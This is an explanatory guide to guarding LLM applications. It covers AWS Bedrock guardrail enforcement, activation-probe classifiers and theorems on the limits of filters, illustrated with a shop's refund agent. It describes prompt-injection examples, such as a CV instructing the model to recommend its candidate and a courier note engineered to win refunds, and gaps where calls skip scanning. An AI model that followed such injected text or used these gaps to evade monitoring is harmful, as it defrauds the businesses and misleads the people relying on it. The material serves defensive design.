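Bedrock masks only the text it gives the model, so the shop should also redact the copy it saves in the conversation history. Otherwise the shop sends the card number back to Bedrock on the next turn, and the number reaches the model if the developer has tagged only the latest message for scanning.

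### Rejecting calls without the required guardrail

A developer can still leave the guardrail out of the call. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* (2025) describes a way to reject such calls, which AWS added in March 2025. IAM is the AWS system that controls what each role (a set of permissions for a person or program) can do. An administrator can add the condition `bedrock:GuardrailIdentifier` to a role's policy. If a call then names a different guardrail or none, Bedrock returns an "access denied" error and the model doesn't run.

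Each of AWS's sample policies contains three rules. One allows model calls with the required guardrail, another denies calls without it, and the last lets the role use the guardrail. The denial matters because another policy may allow the role to call models, and a denial overrides that permission.

The administrator can require one numbered version of the guardrail, whose rules nobody can change. One of the samples instead accepts any numbered version. This saves the administrator from editing the policy after every update, but a developer could choose an old version with weaker rules.

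The condition applies only to roles that have it, so if the administrator adds it to the support assistant's role but overlooks the nightly job's, the job can still send the model unscanned text. The monitoring company Datadog has an automated check for this mistake, *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*, which flags any policy that allows model calls without a guardrail condition.

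AWS also warns that the condition doesn't stop a user from leaving harmful text untagged, although the guardrail still scans the whole reply.

The condition can also break services built on top of the models. Bedrock Agents, AWS's service for running agents, makes several model calls when an application uses it, and some of them don't include the guardrail, so IAM rejects them and the agent stops working. An answer on AWS re:Post, AWS's user forum, gives this as a possible cause of one customer's errors. AWS recommends a separate role without the condition for these services. Datadog's check would correctly flag that role, because some of its model calls go unscanned.

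### Enforcing a guardrail across an organisation

Since April 2026, Bedrock has been able to add a guardrail automatically to every model call from the accounts a company's administrator selects. The administrator chooses the guardrail in the company's main AWS account. The access-policy condition rejects a call that lacks the guardrail, whereas organisation-wide enforcement scans the call anyway, so older programs keep working without changes.

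An administrator can also set a guardrail for a single account, and a developer can name one in the call. If all three are present, Bedrock applies them all and follows the strictest rule where they overlap, so the support team can add a rule about card numbers but can't weaken the company's rule about violence.

The administrator chooses "Comprehensive" or "Selective" scanning separately for the system instructions and the messages. The results are in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*:

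| Setting | System instructions | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive (the default) | scans everything | scans everything |
| Selective, with tags | scans the tagged text | scans the tagged text |
| Selective, without tags | scans nothing | scans everything |

The example policy on the same page uses "Selective" for system instructions and "Comprehensive" for messages, which suits an application whose instructions never change. But if the recruiters' assistant puts untagged CVs in its system instructions, the guardrail skips them, as TrueFoundry's gateway does.

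The guardrail built into Converse skips tool results, and AWS's description of the "Comprehensive" setting doesn't mention them. A team that depends on this setting can test it by putting a forbidden word in a tool result and seeing whether the guardrail finds it.

Some calls can still go unscanned. The administrator has to create a guardrail and a setting for each region, the geographical area where AWS runs the model, and calls in a region that the policy leaves out get no enforced scan. The administrator can also exclude models, and a model on both the included and excluded lists is excluded. AWS's example excludes two embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, because guardrails don't support them and the calls would otherwise fail.

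If the policy contains the wrong guardrail identifier, every Bedrock call in the affected accounts fails, so one typing error could stop the shop's assistant and all its other AI services. According to AWS's launch article, a wrong identifier can also leave safeguards unenforced. AWS advises administrators to start with a few accounts and check which policy each one has received.

Bedrock also accepts model calls at a second web address, `bedrock-mantle`, in formats used by OpenAI and Anthropic. The access-policy condition covers InvokeModel, Converse and their streaming versions, and AWS's instructions for testing organisation-wide enforcement list the same four interfaces. A company should therefore test whether its guardrail applies at the second address, or block access to it.

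### Classifiers that read the model's activations

A gateway or an attached guardrail still examines text and has to predict how the model will interpret it. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input instead. The model computes these from the input it actually receives, including the chat template and anything else the provider added. The probe therefore doesn't need its own tokeniser or copy of the text, which could differ from the model's.

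In its simplest form, the probe calculates a probability of harm after each token:

*p_t* = σ(*w* · *a_t* + *b*)

Here *a_t* is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* contains a weight for each activation, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The developers learn *w* and *b* from labelled examples. Running the probe takes very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on one open model uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

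Cunningham and colleagues work at Anthropic, whose earlier system used separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real conversations. Both systems aim to stop users from getting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

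In the new system, a probe monitors every conversation while the model writes. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word can't trigger it. If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the conversation to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads the prompt and reply together. The final score combines both:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

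The researchers ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. For 100,000 requests, that is about 5,500 second checks and 50 refusals. They also compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million test queries |
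|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. The drop in refusals is much smaller when measured against the rebuilt older design (0.073%) than against the 0.38 percentage points in the original paper, and two of the designs that use more compute refused slightly less traffic than the probe.

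The improvement in security is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to break the probe system. They found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. At the older design's rate they would have found about four, but the difference could be partly luck.

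### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The company has used the findings to add such probes to Gemini. These probes examine only the input, so they could stop a request before the model starts its reply.

The main difficulty was long prompts. A basic probe averages its score over all the tokens, and a harmful request of 100 tokens hardly changes the average of a 900,000-token prompt. The improved probe calculates a weighted average for every group of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute it. The table compares both with a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

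| Error | Basic probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks in short prompts missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks reworded by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

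The improved probe did about as well as the judge on short attacks and better on long ones, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It did much worse on attacks that unfolded over several turns or that another model had reworded, so a probe can miss an attack even with access to the actual model input. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is no longer a current model, and a newer one might do better.

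Kramár and colleagues then used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to the judge. This combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlapped. Lan and colleagues had to send over 90% of texts to their judge in a similar arrangement, but they were aiming for a 1% miss rate on a different kind of attack.

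Neither of the two papers on probes measures prompt injection. A probe trained to recognise weapons questions or cyberattacks might not flag a CV that tells the model to recommend the candidate. An application that uses a hosted model can't add its own probe because it doesn't receive the activations. A company that runs an open model can train one, but has to train another whenever it changes the model.

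### Which of the five conditions each design meets

| Design | What it secures | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway scan | the gateway sends the text it scanned | coverage and timing depend on the settings; the model may read the text differently; direct calls avoid the scan |
| Guardrail named in the call | the model receives the scanned or masked text; in the default mode, the verdict comes before the reply | tool results and untagged text; differences in reading; calls that name no guardrail |
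| Access-policy condition | no unscanned calls from that role through the four listed interfaces | other roles; gaps in what the guardrail scans |
| Organisation-wide enforcement | no unscanned calls from the selected accounts, regions and models; with "Comprehensive", tags can't reduce coverage | tool results, until tested; differences in reading; other providers |
| Activation probe | the probe works from the same text as the model, all of it, read in the same way, on every call the provider monitors | text shown or tools run before the probe reacts |

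The access-policy condition only makes sure that the scan runs, so a company still has to check what the guardrail covers. The probe's advantage is smaller in a two-stage system, because the second classifier reads text and can misinterpret it.

### The costs of leaving the scan to the provider

AWS's enforcement applies only to models on Bedrock. If the shop keeps a backup model with another provider, it needs a second set of rules there, with different categories and thresholds. The same complaint might pass on one model and fail on the other. The shop also has to update both sets whenever its policy changes. A separate scan with ApplyGuardrail avoids this duplication.

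Developers also have less control over thresholds. An attached guardrail applies thresholds set in advance, whereas a separate scan that returns scores lets developers choose the thresholds in their application. Because the strictest rule takes precedence, a creative writing tool can't loosen a company-wide rule that suits a financial service. The administrator can give the two applications different policies by putting them in separate accounts. The provider sets the thresholds for its own activation probes, and customers can't adjust them.

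The shop may also find it harder to learn what happened. A Bedrock response lists the enforced guardrail and its findings, and the customer can log the full request and reply. But according to an answer on AWS re:Post, calls through `bedrock-mantle` don't appear in these logs, though they should still appear in AWS's general record of account activity. A team that looks for unscanned calls only in the model logs would miss any made through `bedrock-mantle`.

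AWS charges for each enforced guardrail, so the shop may pay for three scans of the same message if the organisation, the account and the application each have a guardrail. The scans also count towards the quota of the account that makes the call. Before turning on enforcement, the shop should check that this quota covers its busiest day.

### Scans where the application doesn't call a model

An attached scan runs only when an application calls a model, but an agent can do harm between calls. When the shop's refund agent outputs a payment request, the model call is over and the payment tool runs next. A scan attached to the following model call would run after the money had been sent.

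This is the strongest reason to keep some separate scans, such as a call to InvokeGuardrailChecks before a tool starts. A second scan after the tool returns covers the results that Converse skips.

An administrator can't require these separate scans the way they can require an attached guardrail. AWS's *Set up permissions* explains that InvokeGuardrailChecks has no stored guardrail that an access policy can refer to. The policy can allow a program to use the interface but can't require particular checks, so the developer could still forget the one for prompt injection.

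A gateway for tools can make such scans mandatory. In TrueFoundry's gateway, a tool runs only if all the checks before the call pass. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes a similar feature that AWS added in June 2026. The feature scans the input of every call that an agent makes through the gateway to a tool, a model or another agent, and the output of every action the agent is authorised to take. The scans run outside the agent's code, so the agent's developer can't leave them out. The shop still has to stop the agent from reaching the payment tool by another route.

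However, a text scan isn't enough to approve a payment. A request to refund £80 on an order contains no harmful text, even if the order cost £20 or belongs to someone else. The payment tool should look up the order, check the customer and the amount, and refuse the refund if either is wrong.

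## What can a separate scan not guarantee, even on identical text?

Even if the shop has met all five conditions, so that the verdict applies to the text the model receives, the verdict is only a prediction of what the model will do with that text. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a request that produced a harmless reply in testing can produce a harmful one later.

The text may also contain nothing for a scanner to find. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, misleading the model as a fraudster misleads a person. For example, a courier's note might say that a parcel arrived broken and that the shop has promised a full refund. An honest courier could write the same words, so whether the note is an attack depends on what happened to the parcel, which no scan of the text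 can establish.

### A proof about fast filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a limit on filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Their setting resembles scan-then-call. The filter checks each prompt without access to the model's internals, and it has to let nearly all innocent prompts through, because otherwise it could avoid every miss by blocking everything. In plain words, the theorem is:

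*For every varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.*

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a chosen number of steps to solve. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. Nobody has proved that the best-known puzzles have this property, though decades of experience in cryptography support it.

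Under the theorem, the same model defeats every fast filter, so replacing one scanner with another wouldn't help. But Ball and colleagues prove only that such a model exists. They constructed it for the proof and describe its behaviour as contrived. On nearly all innocent prompts, it behaves exactly like an ordinary model, so normal testing would be unlikely to reveal the difference.

They argue that one such model is enough because an outside supplier can't inspect the models its filter will protect, so a filter meant to work for any model would have to work for this one too. The theorem doesn't show whether the shop's scanner works for the one model it uses.

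"Much faster" also has a precise meaning. If the model's running time grows with a number *t*, the theorem rules out filters whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^*ε*, where *ε* is a number between 0 and 1 that the proof doesn't specify. As a rough example, if *ε* were 0.5 and *t* were a trillion steps, the theorem would rule out filters that take far fewer than a million steps. A filter a thousand times faster than the model would take a billion steps, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

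The peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that filtering needs computing resources comparable to the model's own. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which does not rule out filters that use much less computation than the model but are not extremely fast. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) applies the result even more broadly, to any filter-based system and any future technology.

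### What the theorem means for a real scanner

The theorem doesn't give a miss rate or show that ordinary attacks are hard to detect. It concerns harmful prompts that somebody has deliberately constructed for a model able to act on them. Even a small classifier may easily catch a crude injection in a CV.

The theorem also requires the innocent prompts to be varied. If the shop replaced its chat box with a menu and a field for an order number, a filter could check each request against the few forms it allows. The theorem wouldn't apply, and the filter could be fast and exact. Developers can therefore avoid the problem in parts of an application that don't need free text.

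Ball and colleagues also tested two real scanners on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts in five ways, Llama Guard 2 let through between 66% and 88%, and ShieldGemma between 78% and 92%. These results are evidence that small scanners miss many attacks, but they don't test the theorem. Both scanners date from 2024, and their failures on undisguised prompts can be explained without cryptography. The researchers give only two examples for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a leading commercial model.

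The theorem may still matter in practice. Ball and colleagues point out that weaknesses that looked artificial in theory have later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. They also prove that if a model has secretly been made to help the attacker, even a filter slower than the model can fail. That could matter to a company that downloads an open model from an unknown source.

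A second theorem shows that a filter scanning the reply can fail even if it uses more computation than the model. This applies only when it's hard to judge from the reply whether it will cause harm, as with a complex business plan. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't affect the shop's check for card numbers in replies.

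They conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. Activation probes have this access, but the theorem doesn't show that it is enough, and the probes for Gemini still missed many reworded attacks.

### Does every finite set of guardrails fail?

Vassilev (2026) reaches a broader conclusion in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, without assuming anything about speed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where he is a senior scientist, announced the article as a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement.

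The proof in Vassilev's 2025 preprint concerns this statement about a forbidden prompt *x*:

*Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.*

Suppose a checker could verify this statement for some forbidden prompt *x*. A short program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such an *x*, and output it. The program consists of a fixed part plus the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write (20 bits if *n* is a million). For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs *x*, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true for some of them.

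This is a limit on what a checker can prove about the length of programs, but a scanner can block a prompt without proving anything about program length. For example, a scanner that blocks every message can't verify the statement either, but no prompt gets past it. Vassilev concludes that some prompt evades any set of guardrails, but the preprint doesn't show that a checker lets *x* through whenever it can't prove this statement about *x*.

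*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more precise result for guards that check a model's output. If the model can produce any text of any length, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some program can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. The same reasoning applies to prompts, since a perfect scanner would be such a program.

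A guard can perfectly enforce a list of banned phrases, but no guard can perfectly enforce a policy against programs that would do something harmful when run, because no program can predict the behaviour of every other program. Any guard that blocks everything such a policy forbids also blocks infinitely many permitted texts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that run code and shows that no finite blacklist can include every dangerous program.

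Real systems limit the length of their text, which changes the mathematical answer. With finitely many possible texts, a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, and so does a perfect scanner. Vassilev replies that nobody could test all the prompts that fit in a modern context window. A window of a million tokens, with 100,000 different tokens to choose from, allows about 10^5,000,000 prompts. He is right about testing, but a perfect scanner could still exist even though nobody knows how to build one.

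Amer and colleagues also stress that their result sets no minimum for the average error. For any distribution of texts, some guard blocks every forbidden text and almost never blocks a permitted one, though no general method can construct such a guard for every policy. A guard can make infinitely many errors and still have a very low error rate if the texts it gets wrong hardly ever occur. Even if every scanner fails on some prompt, the shop still has to measure how often its own fails and how easily an attacker can find a failure.

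The practical advice accompanying Vassilev's article is sound regardless of the proof. NIST recommends constantly testing with "red teams" that search for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang of the security company 1Password suggests running a set of attacks automatically whenever a team changes the model, the prompt or an agent's settings. Ordinary test results, such as the miss rates of the scanners that Lan and colleagues compared, are enough to justify this.

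### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose the shop receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its scanner catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real attacks, even though the scanner correctly classifies about 99% of all requests. If an employee took 30 seconds to review each alarm, reviewing them all would take 84 hours.

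Harmless requests outnumber attacks by about 10,000 to one. For half the alarms to be correct, a scanner that catches 95% of attacks could flag no more than about one harmless request in 10,500. The example also assumes a better scanner than the best one in Lan and colleagues' comparison, which caught only 12.5% of attacks at the example's false-alarm rate of 1%. With that scanner, the shop would miss 87 or 88 of its 100 attacks, and only about one alarm in 800 would be correct.

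The scan still changes how likely a request is to be an attack. The chance is one in 10,000 before the scan, about one in 198,000 if the request passes, and one in 106 if it is flagged. A flag is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a request, though it is weak grounds for accusing a customer.

Raising the threshold would prevent some of these false alarms but miss more attacks. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) proposes the general hypothesis that reducing the remaining risk always makes a system less useful or less convenient. Amer and colleagues point out that blocking more text can also create risks, because the blocked text may include information that people need for their safety. For example, one of the 9,999 blocked customers might be asking how to stop a faulty charger from overheating.

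### Does an imperfect scan still help?

A scan can force attackers to make more attempts. An attacker who succeeds in 5% of independent attempts needs 20 on average, where one might have been enough without the scan. NIST describes the aim as making new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford. Extra attempts take little effort if the attacker can send messages automatically from free accounts, so the shop should also limit how many messages each account can send. In practice, attempts aren't independent. Twenty versions of the same attack may all fail, and an attacker who can see which messages the scanner blocks may learn how to avoid it.

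The attacker's 19 failed attempts would each raise an alarm on the same account, while a harmless customer who sent 20 messages would raise 0.2 alarms on average. Sorting accounts by number of alarms is therefore much more useful than reading 10,094 alarms one at a time. Some honest customers will also appear near the top, such as a programmer who keeps pasting code that the scanner flags.

Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises logging tool calls and even the model's full inputs and outputs. Failed tool calls deserve particular attention because they may come from an attacker who is still refining an attack. These logs can help the shop investigate the five attacks that passed the scan without raising an alarm.

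The objection is that a scan may create false confidence. The same advice tells organisations to be extremely sceptical of any supplier that claims to stop prompt injection outright. The danger is greatest when a team gives the model more power because a scan is in place. Amer and colleagues express the expected loss from attackers, per request, as at least

*α* × *σ* × *λ*

where *α* is the chance that a request comes from an attacker, *σ* is the chance that the attack succeeds, and *λ* is the smallest loss from a success. Suppose that, without a scan, all 100 attacks on the shop's refund agent succeed and each costs £20. The total loss is £2,000. The shop then adds the scanner, which stops 95 of the attacks, and feels safe enough to raise the refund limit to £500. If the other five attacks each take the full amount, the shop loses £2,500, more than it lost without the scanner.

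The numbers are invented, but they show that a scan can reduce the number of successful attacks and still leave the shop worse off. A lower average error rate also doesn't protect the shop if attackers concentrate on the texts the scanner gets wrong.

### Limiting what the model may do

The shop can't know *σ* exactly, and *σ* changes as attackers learn. The shop has much more control over *λ*, because it decides what the model may do. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* explains that a browser agent can take many of the same actions as its user, so a successful attack could do equally broad damage, including sending money and deleting files. An agent without access to a payment tool can't send money, even if an attacker persuades it to try.

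Ordinary code outside the model can enforce such a limit. The payment tool applies the same rule whether the request came from an honest customer's complaint or an injection. The table gives some limits for the shop's refund agent.

| Limit | What a missed attack can still do |
|---|---|
| The tool identifies the customer from the login, not from the model's request | affect that customer's own orders |
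| Refunds go to the original card, once per order, up to £50 | obtain up to £50 for an order that doesn't qualify |
| Refunds above a daily total of £1,000 need a person's approval | use up the allowance, so that honest customers have to wait |
| A separate model without tools reads the courier's note and can return only "lost", "damaged" or "delivered" | cause the wrong choice of the three |
| The agent can't open outside web addresses or send email | put misleading text in its reply to the customer |

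With the £50 limit, five missed attacks cost at most £250 if each involves one order. If the scanner failed completely and all 100 attacks succeeded, the loss would be at most £5,000, and the daily limit could reduce it further. These limits hold even if the supplier's claim of 95% detection is wrong.

Amer and colleagues explain why a check on actions can be exact, unlike a check on text. A monitor that stops a program whenever its next action is on a list of forbidden actions makes no mistakes, because it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. This works only if the harmful actions are listed in advance and the monitor can observe every action and stop it in time.

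Exact checks can also protect specific pieces of data. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that searched each reply for known secret values before the user received it. The filter prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test eventually failed. However, such a filter detects only the forms of a secret that its developer anticipated, and it can't determine whether a refund is fair. If the model doesn't need a secret, the shop should leave it out of the request.

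It is useful to choose a model's permissions based on who wrote the text it is reading. David C of the NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable deputies". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special rights for someone who has fewer rights. A candidate can't open other candidates' files, but the recruiters' assistant can, so a candidate could put an instruction in their CV to try to use the assistant's access. While the assistant reads that CV, it should have access only to that candidate's application and the job description.

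An agent that needs approval for many actions saves its users less time. Approval protects the shop only if the person approving has the time and information to refuse. Someone who approves hundreds of refunds an hour without checking the orders adds little protection.

Permissions can't prevent harm caused by the text the model writes. For example, an injection that the scan misses could make the recruiters' assistant praise a weak candidate without using any forbidden tool. The company can prevent the model from rejecting or advancing anyone by itself, but a recruiter who relies on its summary may still make the wrong decision. Recruiters can reduce that risk by reading the original CVs of the candidates they shortlist, though this won't help a strong candidate whom the summary ranked too low to be shortlisted. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not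 be a good use for a language model.
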